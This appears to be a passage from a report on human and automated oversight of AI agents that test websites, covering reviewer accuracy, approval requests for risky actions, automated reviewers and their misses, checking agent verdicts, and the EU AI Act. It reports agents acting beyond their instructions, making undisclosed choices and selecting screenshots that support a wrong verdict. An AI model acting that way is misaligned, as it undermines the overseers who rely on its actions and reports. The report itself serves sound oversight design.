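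Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

Skill in Python also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For website testing, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the application, whether or not they have used agents before.

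Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed in fuller tests. Practice may explain part of the rise. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern is a reason to tell reviewers regularly which defects they missed.

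Software can also search the record of a run before a person reviews it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices the agent did not mention, such as an assumption about a missing requirement, and show the user the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends grouping related changes so that a person reviews a finished unit of work instead of scattered actions. A testing team could list every data record that a run created, changed or deleted. If the run was on staging, the reviewer can then reset the copy. The list also helps with repairs on a live site, but the changes will already have taken effect there.

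### Fewer approvals, reserved for risky actions

Several researchers propose asking for approval only when an action could do real damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that read-only steps may need no interruption, while steps that change data may need confirmation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for a preview or approval before high-impact actions. Neither paper tests its proposal on users.

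In the classified-ads test, only steps 7 and 9 change the site's content, so an agent could ask for approval before those two steps instead of before every action. In a suite of 60 similar tests with 20 actions each, this would reduce the number of approval requests from 1,200 to 120. Risky actions may also be rare in other work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although an AI model classified the actions without complete information about what happened afterwards.

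Fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, the group that wrote rules had fewer requests but weaker protection. The cause is uncertain because Yan compared complete designs rather than individual features. Writing the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

Deciding which actions are risky is also difficult. In the spa experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a booking was dangerous only because of a fact on another page. Requiring approval for every booking would interrupt many safe ones, while allowing all bookings would let the dangerous one through. A button's label may also fail to show what the button does, especially in an application with defects.

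An automated reviewer can consider more context, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested an earlier version of the company's reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The reviewer let 17% of them through and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

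Consent is particularly hard to judge in testing. The instruction "delete the comment" in a test case clearly authorises a deletion, but not of a customer's comment. The reviewer in that version received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the content the agent had read. This design protects the reviewer from hostile text, but it might also leave the reviewer unable to tell whose comment the agent is about to delete.

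Data from real use gives some support for automated review. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the overall rate of harm in either mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

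The evidence favours fewer approval requests where technical limits already keep mistakes small. A team testing on a resettable copy of a site gains little from approving each click. On a live site, it makes sense to request approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, and to state the exact record, recipient or amount in the request. Nobody is there to approve actions during overnight tests, so these need another arrangement. Anthropic ends an unattended run if its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. A testing harness could do the same and report the result as inconclusive.

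### Checking verdicts

Approval requests and live supervision mainly control what the agent does to the site. A harmless run can still end in a wrong verdict, so a person has to check the reported defects and at least some of the passes.

A useful defect report contains the failed assertion, the expected result, the page address, and screenshots from before and after the action. The harness should capture this evidence at every step, because an agent that misread the page may select screenshots that support its mistake. In the Magentic-UI studies, some people accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence. A reviewer should therefore compare the page with the requirement before reading the agent's explanation.

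The record should also include the steps the agent took, since an agent can reach the right page in the wrong way. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Implementing the Remote Agent Execution Evidence Gate for Browser Workflows* (2026) recommends keeping the record of actions and approvals with exact visual comparisons and checks of the page's structure. The briefing describes itself as AI-powered and offers no measurements, but this advice would help in a case like the missing "Cancel" button, where the final page looks correct.

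The number of alarms determines how much time this takes. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, the agent raised about 453 alarms, of which 44 were real. At five minutes each, they take about 38 hours to review:

453 × 5 minutes = 2,265 minutes ≈ 38 hours

That is about 51 minutes of review for each real defect. The five-minute figure is an assumption, but it matches the Volvo tester's estimate of five hours for about 60 tests. If running a test by hand also took five minutes, all 1,000 would take 83 hours, so the agent would save 45 hours but miss six defects. Hurried reviewers would miss more. If they wrongly dismissed one real alarm in ten, they would miss about four more defects, and the share found would fall from 88% to about 79%.

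Cutting false alarms saves far more time than reviewing each one faster. At 95% specificity, the agent would raise about 92 alarms, which would take less than eight hours to review. Grouping alarms by cause also helps, since 80 false alarms caused by one small icon would take almost seven hours to review separately.

**Sampling passed tests.** Reviewing alarms never reveals the six defects among the 547 passed tests, so a person has to repeat some of those tests. A random sample of 100 would contain about one of the six defects on average, and none about 30% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need to repeat about 215 tests, which would take 18 hours at five minutes each. Random sampling is still the right way to estimate how often a pass is wrong. To find the most harmful misses, a team should also pick out high-risk tests to repeat, such as those for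 payments, permissions and recently changed features.

A team can measure recall with less effort by planting faults on staging and counting how many the agent reports. If the agent finds 44 of 50, its recall on similar faults is probably between 76% and 94%. The same faults can test the reviewers, since the team knows which alarms the reviewers should confirm. Anthropic used this idea when it swapped a dangerous command into an ordinary session. The team should plant new faults after each update to the agent and remove them before release.

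For a critical assertion, the agent can operate the site while an ordinary script checks whether the assertion passes. The script that counts orders after a live test purchase works this way, and a similar script could check the order total in the shop's database. Neither can detect a wrong total on the confirmation page, so that page needs its own assertion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk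 system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

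Most software testing falls outside the high-risk rules because the classification depends on a system's purpose. Annex III covers uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, grading students and some kinds of law enforcement. An agent that checks whether an online shop's cart works does none of these. An agent that tests a bank's loan form with invented applicants does not decide who gets a loan either, although the bank's credit-scoring system may be high-risk.

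The answer could change if an organisation uses the agent for another purpose. The employment rules could apply if an employer used the agent's records to evaluate individual testers' performance, and the rules for critical infrastructure could apply if the agent acted as a safety component in running an electricity supply.
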